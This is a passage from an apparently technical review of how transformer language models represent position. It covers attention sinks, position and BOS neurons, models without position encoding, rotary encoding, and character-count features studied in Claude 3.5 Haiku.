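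A head that switches between these states needs some signal about when to attend to BOS. Gurnee and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that provide it. They gave each pair of a neuron and a later head the score

$$h_n = (w_{\mathrm{out}}W_Q)\cdot k_{\mathrm{BOS}}$$

where $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1, $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix, and $k_{\mathrm{BOS}}$ is its key for the BOS token. A positive score means that the neuron, when it fires, moves the head's query towards the BOS key, which should increase attention to BOS. A negative score means the opposite.

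$h_n$ doesn't measure how a neuron changes the attention scores of the other keys. Suppose BOS has an attention score of 2 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, so BOS gets 42% of the attention. If the neuron raises only the score for BOS by 1, its share rises to 67%. If the neuron raises all the scores by 1, its share stays at 42%, although $h_n$ is the same. A neuron with a high $h_n$ is therefore only a candidate for changing how much attention BOS gets.

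Gurnee and colleagues tested candidate neurons by path ablation, which removes one neuron's contribution from the input of a single head and leaves it in place everywhere else. They used tokens in the second half of the context because short contexts can give misleading results. For head 0 in layer 5 (L5H0), the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 was neuron 3594 (L4.3594). Removing its positive activations reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the length of the head's output vector. The neuron therefore weakens the head's output when it fires, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an attention deactivation neuron.

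Gurnee and colleagues plotted five more examples of neurons that make attention heads more or less active. Three neurons in layer 14 affect the same head in layer 15, so several neurons can share control of one head. In five of the six published pairs, the neuron is in the layer just before the head. Since the researchers selected these examples, we can't tell from them how many heads have such neurons or how much of a typical head's attention to BOS the neurons control.

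Together with Ran-Milo and colleagues' results, this suggests that the query bias favours the first position by default for every token, while neurons such as L4.3594 raise or lower that preference according to the current token's residual stream. However, the evidence comes from different models, and neither study tested the two mechanisms together. One could check whether the pattern holds in a single model by measuring how $\Delta_1$ and the neurons' contributions vary across tokens in the same heads.

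### Position neurons, BOS neurons and attention deactivation neurons

Position neurons and the 105 BOS neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are defined by when they fire, whereas attention deactivation neurons are defined by their output's effect on an attention head.

| Neuron | Defining property | Where its output enters the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Position neuron | Its activation depends mainly on position | At the positions where it fires |
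| BOS neuron | It activates on the BOS token | At the BOS token |
| Attention deactivation neuron | It increases a later head's attention to BOS | At the token that attends to BOS |

A BOS neuron's output enters the residual stream at the BOS token, so it can directly affect that token's key and value but not the queries of later tokens. BOS neurons could therefore help create the sink, while attention deactivation neurons determine how strongly particular tokens attend to it.

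Some evidence supports this role. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the large-weight neurons they inspected responded to BOS, and Dial found that a small number of MLP weights contribute most of the massive activation. Neither checked whether the BOS neurons write the large coordinates. A simple first test would be to compare the BOS neurons' output weights with the direction of the massive activations in the same model.

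To tell whether a BOS neuron responds to the token or to the first position, one would have to put another token first or move BOS to a later position. The mutual-information test would not help, because its cutoff excludes neurons that fire only at the first position.

It is also unclear how Gurnee and colleagues identified all 105 BOS neurons as universal, since they left the BOS token out of their correlations. A neuron that fired only on BOS would be off at every token they compared. Perhaps these neurons have smaller but consistent activations on other tokens, or the count came from another test.

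A position neuron could also be an attention deactivation neuron. If a neuron fired only late in a text and had a high $h_n$ for some head, that head would attend more to BOS later in the text, as L2H7 does. Scoring the known position neurons with $h_n$ would take little compute and might show whether GPT-2 uses any of them this way.

### Other ways to form a sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that their circuit cannot be a general explanation of attention sinks. Sinks also appear in models without query biases, in transformers without MLP layers, and in transformers without any position encoding, so no part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary in every architecture. They studied only one small, fully trained model, so their results do not show when the circuit forms during training or whether larger GPT-2 models use it.

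Even massive activations are not essential to the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the normalization can suppress them while preserving the sink. Dial found something similar in a GPT-2-style model trained with a separate learned vector that replaced the residual stream at the BOS token after each MLP layer. The learned vectors' coordinates stayed between −3 and 3, but later tokens still gave BOS substantial attention. After normalization, the vectors still had a few dominant coordinates. This suggests that later heads need a recognizable direction at the first position, and that very large activations are only one way to produce it.

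The causal mask can also mark the first position, because the token there can attend only to itself. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink in LLaMA models to this asymmetry, which early MLP layers amplify. GPT-2 has the same mask, which may explain why some excess attention remains on its first position even without position vectors.

Ran-Milo and colleagues do not claim to explain why training produces a sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they limit how much attention mixes information between tokens. That fits the small BOS outputs in GPT-2 medium, since a head that attends to BOS copies little from other tokens. But this argument explains only why a model might need a token with a small output. The first position is a convenient choice because every later token can attend to it.

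## Do position neurons form in models with no position encoding?

The causal mask makes every position different, not just the first, because each token can attend to one more token than the one before it. A model with no position encoding (NoPE) can use this to work out a token's approximate position, and position neurons form in such a model too.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models on part of the Pile, varying only how each model received position information. One method, ALiBi, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

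| Position encoding | 125M parameters, 1,024 tokens | 1.3B parameters, 1,024 tokens | 1.3B parameters, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.15 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| Learned table | 22.04 | 13.05 | 12.72 |
| Sinusoidal table | 21.49 | 12.93 | 12.62 |
| ALiBi | 19.94 | 12.51 | 12.06 |

The NoPE models did worst in every comparison, but models with learned position embeddings did only slightly better. Haviv and colleagues describe this gap as nearly constant across text lengths, although it triples from 0.05 to 0.15 at 2,048 tokens. This would be expected if a NoPE model had trouble telling late positions apart, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

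A model without position encoding needs the causal mask to learn position. Masked language models have no causal mask, because they predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Leaving out position encoding raised the perplexity of one such model from about 4 to 147.

### What the probes found

Haviv and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of each layer of the 1.3B models. Each probe was a small two-layer network that predicted which of 1,024 positions a token held. Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 256 positions.

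In the NoPE model, the first probe did no better than chance, but within four layers the vectors contained clear information about position. By the middle layers, the probe was about as accurate as in the model with a learned table. The probe's predictions were good early in the text and less certain later.

The probe also recovered absolute position better from the NoPE model than from the ALiBi model, which had the lowest perplexity of the four. How accurately a probe can recover absolute position is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts text.

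To test whether a NoPE model needs word order, Haviv and colleagues shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen token in each of 100 texts. The average loss on the chosen token rose from about 4 to about 11, close to the 12.5 that a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would give. This shows that order matters, but not whether the model counts earlier tokens, because shuffling doesn't change how many tokens come before each place in the text.

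### Counting with one even head

A single attention head can do the counting. Suppose a head gives the same score to every token it can attend to, and the text starts with a BOS token. At position $t$, counting BOS as the first, the softmax gives each of the $t$ tokens a weight of $1/t$. If the BOS token's value vector is a unit vector $u$, and the other tokens' value vectors have no component along $u$, the head's output $o_t$ satisfies

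$$o_t \cdot u = \frac{1}{t}$$

The residual stream now has a positional direction, although the model received no position vectors. The signal is strong at the start and very coarse later, falling by 0.009 from the 10th position to the 11th but by only one millionth from the 1,000th to the 1,001st.

An error of 5% in the weight leads to an error of about 5% in the position inferred from it, which is half a position at the 10th token and 50 positions at the 1,000th. Real heads never ignore content completely, so some error of this kind is inevitable, and it would explain why the probe's predictions became less certain further into the text.

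Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that there are weights with which the first layer of a NoPE model recovers absolute position, given a BOS token. They do not prove that training finds such weights. Haviv and colleagues' model took several layers to build up its estimate of position.

There is some evidence that trained models have the ingredients. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) found in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that attention was close to even in the lowest layer of a NoPE model trained on web text. But they averaged over all the heads in the layer, so heads with opposite preferences could have cancelled out. Gibson showed that some individual first-layer heads in GPT-2 small attend almost evenly, but that model also has a position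 table.

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that adding a BOS token fixed NoPE models' failures on counting tasks at training lengths, but helped less on longer inputs. Adding BOS also worked for rotary models, so it may help with counting for reasons other than the $1/t$ signal.

### Neurons that switch only once

Voita and colleagues suspected that models with no position encoding (NoPE) use position neurons to encode position, so they trained the NoPE version of their 125M model to test this. After 300,000 batches, it had many strong position neurons but no oscillatory ones. It relied on simpler types, such as both-extremes neurons with a single threshold.

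In a model without a position table, these neurons can only reshape the position signal that attention supplies, for example by turning a gradual decline into a sharp boundary.

The $1/t$ signal would explain why these neurons switch only once. LayerNorm and the token aside, a neuron that reads this signal has the input

$$\frac{k}{t} + b$$

where $k$ depends on its input weights. This rises or falls steadily, so it crosses zero at most once. With $k = 100$ and $b = -1$, the neuron is on before the 100th position and off after it. Reversing both signs gives a neuron that is on only after the 100th position.

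Later boundaries should also be more blurred. The example neuron's input is −0.09 ten positions past its boundary at 100. A neuron with $k = 1{,}000$ and a boundary at 1,000 has an input of only −0.01 ten positions past it, so a much smaller effect from the text could turn the neuron back on.

To switch on and off repeatedly, a neuron in a later layer would have to combine several of these simpler neurons. Subtracting a neuron that is on before the 200th position from one that is on before the 400th gives a neuron that is on between the two. Each further stretch needs another pair of boundaries, many of them late in the text, where the signal is weakest. A learned table of position embeddings can supply a repeating wave directly, although Luo and Love found no clear one in OPT-125M's table.

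There seems to be no published test of this explanation, and training time is a serious alternative. Oscillatory neurons appeared late even in the version with position encoding, so the NoPE model may have been further behind in developing them at 300,000 batches.

This is plausible because NoPE models seem to learn position slowly. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) argues that attention heads in NoPE models can develop positional preferences only at a limited rate. In the paper's comparison on 16 billion tokens of web text, a model with rotary encoding had a lower loss than a NoPE model throughout training.

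Training the NoPE model for longer would help decide between the two explanations. If oscillatory neurons appeared after, say, 600,000 batches, the $1/t$ signal could at most have delayed them. The models released by Haviv and colleagues would not help, because they were trained for only 10,000 steps.

### Variance and similarity

The causal mask also affects attention outputs in ways that do not require a BOS token. The average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than the average of a few, because their differences cancel out. Chi and colleagues show that in a randomly initialized NoPE model with even attention, each coordinate of the attention output at position $t$ has variance

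$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{t}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and input vectors. They could train a probe to recover position from such a model without training the model itself, even when its inputs were random vectors.

This signal survives LayerNorm, even though LayerNorm removes differences in length. LayerNorm acts on the sum of the token's own vector and the attention output, and only the attention output shrinks with position, so the token's own vector makes up a growing share of the normalized total at later positions. With Chi and colleagues' settings ($d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$), the attention output has 236 times the variance of the token's own vector at the first position, and the two variances are equal at the 236th.

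In Chi and colleagues' trained model, the variance in the lowest layer still fell with position roughly as predicted, but the variance in higher layers differed from the prediction.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that position lies in the similarity between nearby vectors. Two neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same set of earlier tokens. If attention is even and the value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $s$ and $t$, with $s < t$, is

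$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}$$

The 10th and 20th positions have a similarity of 0.71, and the 1,000th and 1,010th have a similarity of 0.995, so nearby positions are also harder to tell apart by this signal late in the text.

Zuo and colleagues trained small six-layer NoPE models on tasks such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. They measured how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the closer of two earlier tokens. For the token embeddings, this happened about half the time, as expected by chance. After the first layer, it happened at least 97% of the time in untrained models and 80% to 95% in trained ones. By the last layer of the trained models, the rate had fallen to between 76% and 85%.

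Zuo and colleagues then compared probes that received a token's whole vector, its variance, or its similarity to the vector at the last position. Similarity did best in almost every layer. In trained models, variance did worse than the whole vector from the second layer on. They conclude that variance alone cannot account for the models' information about position, and that similarity probably cannot either, because neither probe was perfect.

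The comparison's design favours similarity because it compares each token with the vector at the last position, which earlier tokens cannot attend to. Only the last token can compute these similarities, and it could use them to determine how far away each earlier token is. The result is good evidence for a relative position signal, but little evidence of how a token could determine its own absolute position. The inputs were also only 32 tokens long, too short to show whether the signal persists in ordinary text.

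### Which account fits position neurons?

All three signals can coexist, since they all come from averaging over a growing number of tokens. But some are easier for an MLP neuron to use than others.

| Signal | Type of position | What an MLP neuron can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on BOS | Absolute | Read it directly along one direction |
| Variance of attention outputs | Absolute | Fire more often in one part of the text |
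| Similarity of nearby vectors | Relative | Nothing directly, because it receives only one token's vector |

If a neuron's input before the bias varies around zero from text to text with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at position $t$, then with a bias of −0.2 the neuron is on in 34% of texts at the 4th position, 2% at the 100th and almost none at the 400th. At every position, it is on in at most half of texts if the bias is negative and at least half if the bias is positive. Changes in variance alone can therefore produce one-extreme neurons but not both-extremes neurons.

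The both-extremes neurons in Voita and colleagues' NoPE model are therefore evidence for a signal with a fixed direction, such as the weight on BOS. The evidence is not conclusive, because LayerNorm can turn variance into such a signal. If all the vectors share a fixed component, dividing by a length that falls with position makes that component grow with position. Neurons in later layers could also combine the outputs of many weak position neurons in earlier layers.

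Starting each text with two BOS tokens would be an easy way to distinguish between the explanations. In a NoPE model, both tokens would have the same vector at every layer, because the second can attend only to itself and an identical copy. A head that attends evenly to all tokens would then give BOS a total weight of $2/t$, so a neuron that relies on this weight and normally switches off at the 100th position should switch off at about the 200th. If the neuron relies on variance instead, the position where it switches off should hardly change, since one extra token barely affects the average.

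The $1/t$ signal changes fastest at the first few positions, which are also where removing the positional means did the most damage to Dong and colleagues' NoPE version of TinyLlama. But the loss of the attention sink could explain that damage equally well.

### Do NoPE models use absolute or relative position?

Kazemnejad and colleagues also prove that once a NoPE model has recovered absolute position, its later layers can compute attention scores that depend on content and on the distance between two tokens. They then compared the attention patterns of a trained NoPE model with those of models with explicit encodings, on a task of translating commands into actions. The NoPE model's patterns were most like those of a model that adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on distance, and least like those of models with absolute or rotary encodings.

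This suggests that NoPE models mostly use relative position, even though probes can recover absolute position from them. But the measure is lenient because, at each layer, it takes only the distance between the two most similar heads, one from each model, so a single pair can make two layers look alike.

### Models that omit position encoding in some layers

Some recent models leave out position encoding only in their global layers, which attend to the whole text. The other layers usually have rotary encoding, and they use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends to a limited number of recent tokens. The open models Command R7B and Kimi K3 have such global layers, although Kimi K3 combines them with a different kind of local layer.

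Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how the global layers of such hybrids can still get position. If a layer averages evenly over the last $w$ tokens, its outputs at two positions $d$ apart have a cosine similarity of about

$$1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

as long as $d$ is less than $w$, and about zero beyond that. With a window of 128 tokens, two outputs ten positions apart have a similarity of 0.92 anywhere in the text. With attention to the whole text, the similarity would already be 0.995 at the 1,000th position. The local layers therefore prevent the signal from fading along the text.

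Dawes and colleagues found that this pattern in the residual stream became stronger during training in models with 350 million parameters. Heads in the global NoPE layers hardly responded to distance at first, but learned to give higher scores to nearby tokens. The same pattern appeared on random tokens, so it does not come only from nearby words sharing a subject. It also appeared in models whose local layers had no position encoding either, although these failed to train when the window was too large.

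If hybrids encode position mainly in the similarity between vectors, we should expect them to have few position neurons. Dawes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which probes recovered absolute position from models with only global NoPE layers, but not from hybrids. Nobody seems to have run the mutual-information test on a hybrid.

Hybrids still represent some kinds of order. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. They gave each model a list of 20 objects and the boxes that held them, and trained linear probes to recover each item's place in the list.

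| Model, trained on texts of 16,000 tokens | Place in the list | Object paired with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, global attention in every layer | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Rotary encoding, alternating local and global layers | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Same, but no position encoding in global layers | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so 82.7% is still high. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding on hybrids, because a model can count the items in a list without knowing whether the list begins at the 10th token or the 10,000th.

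The loss of accuracy accompanied a change in how the models found the right box. Enouen and Galhotra copied internal vectors from one prompt into another, with the prompts designed so that the answer would show whether the model found the box by its place in the list or by its object. Removing position encoding from the global layers reduced the share of answers that followed the place in the list from 19.4% to 10.0% and raised the share that followed the object from 46.6% to 68.6%. The experiment does not show whether the weaker order signal caused this change or the models represented order less clearly because they used it less.

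Gelberg and colleagues instead remove the position encoding from a model already trained with it. Running the mutual-information test before and after the removal would show whether the model develops new position neurons to make up for the loss or whether its existing ones are enough.

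## What positional features form when attention uses rotary encoding?

Rotary encoding is now the usual choice for language models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It rotates each attention head's queries and keys by angles that depend on position, and adds no position vector to the residual stream. The rotations affect attention scores only through the distance between two tokens, so they give neurons no direct signal of absolute position.

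### How rotation turns position into distance

A head divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates, and each pair can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. Suppose that in one pair the query has length $|q|$ and angle $\phi_q$, and the key has length $|k|$ and angle $\phi_k$. The head turns the query at position $i$ by $\theta i$ and the key at position $j$ by $\theta j$, where $\theta$ is the pair's frequency in radians per token. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair adds

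$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\phi_q - \phi_k + \theta(i-j)\big)$$

to the score. The positions appear only as the difference $i-j$. For example, take a query and a key that both have length 2 and angle 0, with $\theta = 0.5$. At positions 5 and 3, the head turns them by 2.5 and 1.5 radians, and their dot product is $4\cos 1 \approx 2.16$. At positions 105 and 103, it turns them by 52.5 and 51.5 radians, and the dot product is the same.

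The full score is the sum over all pairs, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$ as usual. The frequencies normally follow the formula

$$\theta_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d_h}, \qquad m = 1, \dots, d_h/2$$

In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, each head has 256 coordinates, which form 128 pairs. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, so it completes a full turn in just over six tokens, while the slowest takes more than 58,000.

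ALiBi and the encoding in Google's T5 models also depend only on distance, but they add a number to the attention score instead of rotating the queries and keys. In ALiBi this number falls in proportion to distance, at a fixed rate for each head. In T5 each head learns a separate number for each range of distances. The softmax turns this addition into multiplication, so in both schemes the added number gives the head's positional kernel exactly, whatever the tokens are. With rotary encoding, the content of the query and key sets the height and phase of every wave, so the same head can favour nearby tokens for one query and distant tokens for another.

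### Do heads use fast rotations for position and slow ones for content?

Rotary encoding doesn't force attention to fade with distance, although its designers argued that this fading is why it helps. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. They also show that random queries and keys have an average score of zero at every distance, but this is weaker evidence because random vectors have an average dot product of zero even without rotation.

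A head can attend to the previous token by making all its keys point the same way and turning its queries back by one step before the rotary encoding is applied. In the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, the score then varies as $\cos(i-j-1)$, which is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. An amplitude of about 5 gives the previous token ten times the attention weight of each neighbour.

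One pair is not enough, however, because its cosine repeats. With the same amplitude, the token seven places back would get 82% as much weight as the previous token, and the token 45 places back would get almost the same weight as the previous token. In Gemma 7B, the second-fastest pair turns by 0.93 radians per token, and its cosine at 45 places back is about −0.99, which cancels the fastest pair's peak there. Sharp attention to one distance therefore needs several fast pairs whose cosines peak together only at that distance.

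Barbero and colleagues found heads of this kind in Gemma 7B. In its first layer, head 8 attends to the previous token and head 5 to the current one, and these two heads use the fast pairs most. A head without position encoding cannot reliably attend this way when a token repeats, because nothing distinguishes the copies. This limit matters most in the first layer, since in later layers attention to a BOS token may already have made the copies' vectors different.

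Most of Gemma 7B's heads rely on slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs were longest in every layer, and the fast ones were noticeably long only in the first and last layers. A pair can add at most the product of its query and key lengths to a score. But a slow pair that adds nearly the same amount to every key's score has little effect on attention, because the softmax cancels a shift shared by all scores.

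They suspect that slowly rotating pairs of dimensions carry content, because the rotation hardly changes them over ordinary distances. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. It uses fast pairs, which would let it find the previous token, and a band of slow pairs, which they think keep its attention on BOS.

To test the idea, they trained versions of the smaller Gemma 2B on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and stopped rotating some of the pairs. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from two datasets.

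| Position encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full rotary encoding | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter of pairs not rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter of pairs not rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The gain in the second row is 0.5% on one dataset and about 0.01% on the other, which could easily be chance, though Barbero and colleagues present it as an improvement. It is safer to conclude that the slowest rotations are unnecessary at this length, as one would expect if the pairs they rotate carry content.

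The third row is harder to reconcile with their account, because stopping the fastest rotations also made almost no difference. If the heads have 128 pairs, as in Gemma 7B, the fastest remaining pair turns by only 0.1 radians per token. A head would need an amplitude of about 460 to single out the previous token by a peak in that pair, but only about 23 if it used the edge of the causal mask, as L2H2 does in GPT-2. The model may have learned something similar without the fast pairs, so a trained model's use of them doesn't mean that it needs them.

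### A test on every head

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, scored every head instead of relying on selected examples. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it a list of 256 statements, each pairing a name with a favourite colour, followed by a question about one of the names. They then swapped blocks of the text and compared the attention before and after. A head is positional on that input if its attention stays at the same places, and symbolic if its attention moves with the words.

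Urrutia and colleagues proved that a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic at once only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score. Across the model, the two measures were negatively correlated. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. When they examined each rotation frequency separately, slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, in agreement with the earlier work. The fastest pairs scored highly on both measures, which means their attention was nearly even.

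This last result seems to conflict with the sharp previous-token heads in Gemma 7B, possibly because the test averages attention over each block. A wave that repeats about every six tokens largely averages out over a short statement about a name and a colour. The test can therefore show which part of a long text a head prefers, but it is poorly suited to finding a head that attends to a single neighbouring token.

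Urrutia and colleagues also trained one-head models with a single rotation frequency, which makes cause and effect clearer. Models with slow rotations failed to return the symbol at a given place in a list, and models with fast rotations failed to return the number paired with a given symbol. A third task, returning the most recent of several matches, requires both content and order. A model with one frequency could not solve it, but a model with one unrotated pair of dimensions and one suitably slow rotating pair could.

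In the first task, every list has the same length and the question comes at the end, so an item's distance back from the question determines its place in the list. Rotary encoding supplies only distance, but that is enough here, even though the task appears to require absolute position. It would not be enough for texts of varying length.

### Why absolute position still appears

The rotation cancels absolute position from the score only if the query and key themselves do not depend on it. It also leaves the causal mask in place. Suppose every score is a function $f$ of distance alone. Counting positions from 0, the attention weights are still

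$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}$$

and the sum below the line gains a term with each new position. The mask therefore supplies absolute position much as it does in a model with no position encoding. Attention can write that information into the residual stream, and later layers then compute their queries and keys from it.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tried to measure these effects in three rotary models. They ran each model on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each and sampled 4,000 pairs of positions for every head. For each head, they fitted the attention scores with a separate number for every distance between positions, then added the absolute positions $i$ and $j$ as predictors. They used the increase in the share of variance explained as their measure of absolute position.

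On average, absolute position explained only 1% to 2% of the variance. The highest figure for any single head was 5% in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. In Llama the average was about the same on random tokens, so the effect does not come from the text. Position explained 25% to 31% of the variance for the first five queries, but little after the first 25. The regression detects only a linear trend, so it could miss a signal that rises and falls along the text.

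To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models and repeated the measurement. They attribute what remains to position information in the residual stream and the rest to the mask. The table gives the residual-stream share, calculated in three ways.

| Model | All queries | First five queries | Average of the layers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 39% | 62% |
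| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 12% | 51% | 66% |

Every layer of the Llama model has a share between 50% and 70%, but the share for the whole model is 35%, so these figures can't all have been measured in the same way. Qwen has the lowest share by all three calculations, but Mistral's could be anything from small to dominant, depending on the calculation.

The two sources are also not fully separate. Removing the mask cannot change the first layer's scores, which depend only on the token embeddings and the rotation. It can change later scores, but only by changing what earlier attention layers write into the residual stream. Both sources therefore reach the later scores through the stream. Yet about half of the effect disappears even in Mistral's first layer, which is puzzling. That would make sense if the regression had used attention weights, which the mask affects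 directly, but the paper defines it on scores.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to their architecture. They say the way Qwen scales its rotation frequencies suppresses the residual-stream part, and Mistral's sliding window lets it build up with depth. But the original Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens, and a window that size could not have restricted attention in a 256-token text. Unlike the other two models, Qwen also has no BOS token, which could explain its low share at least as well as its frequencies do.

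### The contribution of the first token

Because of the causal mask, a BOS token at the first position has the same vector in every text, as in GPT-2. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this at several layers of Llama and Mistral, and proposed that this constant vector is an important source of information about absolute position for later tokens.

To test the idea, they replaced the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. With the mask removed, the measure for the first five queries fell by about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. Since the measure was 0.288 in the intact model, the BOS embedding accounts for about 16% of the total effect at those queries.

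This is good evidence that the BOS embedding matters, but weak evidence for the proposed route. Removing the mask let the first token attend to the whole text, so its vector was no longer constant. The other replacements also gave mixed results. Putting an average of later vectors at the first position lowered the measure by 22% when done in layer 11, but raised it by 28% when done in every layer. Ruscio and colleagues say it rose because the replacement vectors varied from text to text.

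Part of the effect at early queries may reflect BOS being an unusual token. Each of the first five queries can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so BOS is the key in a third of their query-key pairs. If BOS gets unusually high or low scores, the regression will show an effect of key position even if the model represents no other position.

The attention sink depends more on the token in these models than in GPT-2, where the first position vector starts it. When BOS was moved to position 8, the strongest head in both Llama and Mistral gave that position over 90% of its attention. In Llama, the strongest head for the first position still gave that position 59%, so being first also has some effect. Qwen forms a strong sink at the first position without any BOS token.

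No single direction in the residual stream seems to carry much of the absolute position that affects the scores. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts position lowered the measure by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the sink lowered it by 8%, less than the 17% drop from switching off 52 random heads.

### Could rotary models have oscillatory neurons?

A BOS token also gives rotary models a way to recover absolute position from distance. If BOS is at position 0, the distance from any token back to it is that token's position. Suppose a head's queries have a component that is the same for every token. Through one rotating pair, that component contributes

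$$A\cos(\theta i + \phi)$$

to the score for BOS, and this wave depends on absolute position. In a model with no position encoding, attention to BOS from a head that attends evenly can only decline. Here it can rise and fall repeatedly.

For example, let the score for BOS at position $i$ be $4 + 2\cos(2\pi i/512)$ and all other scores be 0. The head gives BOS 3% of its attention at position 256, 44% at 512, 1% at 768 and 28% at 1,024. It adds the BOS token's output vector, scaled by these weights, to the residual stream, and an MLP neuron that responds to that vector's direction could switch on and off along the text. Oscillatory neurons are therefore possible in a rotary model, even though it has no position table.

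Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, prove that if the rotations repeat after a whole number of tokens, a transformer can compare a token's rotation with that of BOS and determine, for example, whether its position is odd or even. With the usual frequencies, the rotations never repeat exactly. Models that Jerad and colleagues trained with those frequencies to recognize strings of even length failed on strings longer than those in training. Their result concerns exact counting at any length, though, and a neuron that switches every few hundred tokens needs much less precision.

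It is unknown whether rotary language models have position neurons. No one seems to have published a count of them in Pythia or any other rotary model. The study of universal neurons included Pythia-160M, but the position neurons plotted in its appendix all come from GPT-2 small. The best evidence for positional directions in a rotary model is still the smooth curve that Song and Zhong found in Llama 2's positional means, but this doesn't show whether individual neurons follow the curve.

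### How a model counts characters in a line

The clearest positional features in a recent language model track position within a line of text rather than a token's position in the context. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed which position encoding this model uses, so the study is not evidence about rotary encoding specifically.

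The model has to compute the current line's character count, the usual line length, and whether the next word will fit. None of this comes from a position table. A token may contain one character or ten, and the count restarts after every line break. Adding a paragraph at the start of the document would change every later token's absolute position without changing its place in the line. A feature that tracked this count would normally fail the mutual-information test for position neurons, because across many documents each place in a line occurs at many absolute positions.

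Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability. They looked for the features involved using a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its features responded to the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlapped and grew wider further along the line.

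The features are pieces of one curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150, six directions captured 95% of the variance, and the averages followed a twisting path that resembles a helix. They argue that the curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would need very long vectors to keep 150 counts distinct, and a separate direction for each count, which would use too much of the residual stream. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. They mention GPT-2's position table as an early example of the same shape, but did not test whether the same trade-off produced it.

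Attention heads in the first layer build most of the character count. For the first few tokens after a line break, each of these heads attends to the break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is a rough count based on the number of tokens, at an average of about four characters each, and corrected when recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Different heads switch at different points. Five of them together explain 93% of the variance in the character count, and eleven heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

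### Comparing the count with the line width

At each line break, the model stores the width of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues describe "boundary heads" that compare this width with the current count. The heads' query and key matrices rotate the curves for count and width relative to each other, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

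A boundary head's geometry is similar to that of rotary encoding, but learned weights supply the angle. In rotary encoding, the architecture assigns each position the angle by which its query is rotated. A boundary head instead shifts a vector that already represents a character count, which lets it compare two quantities that the model has computed from the text.

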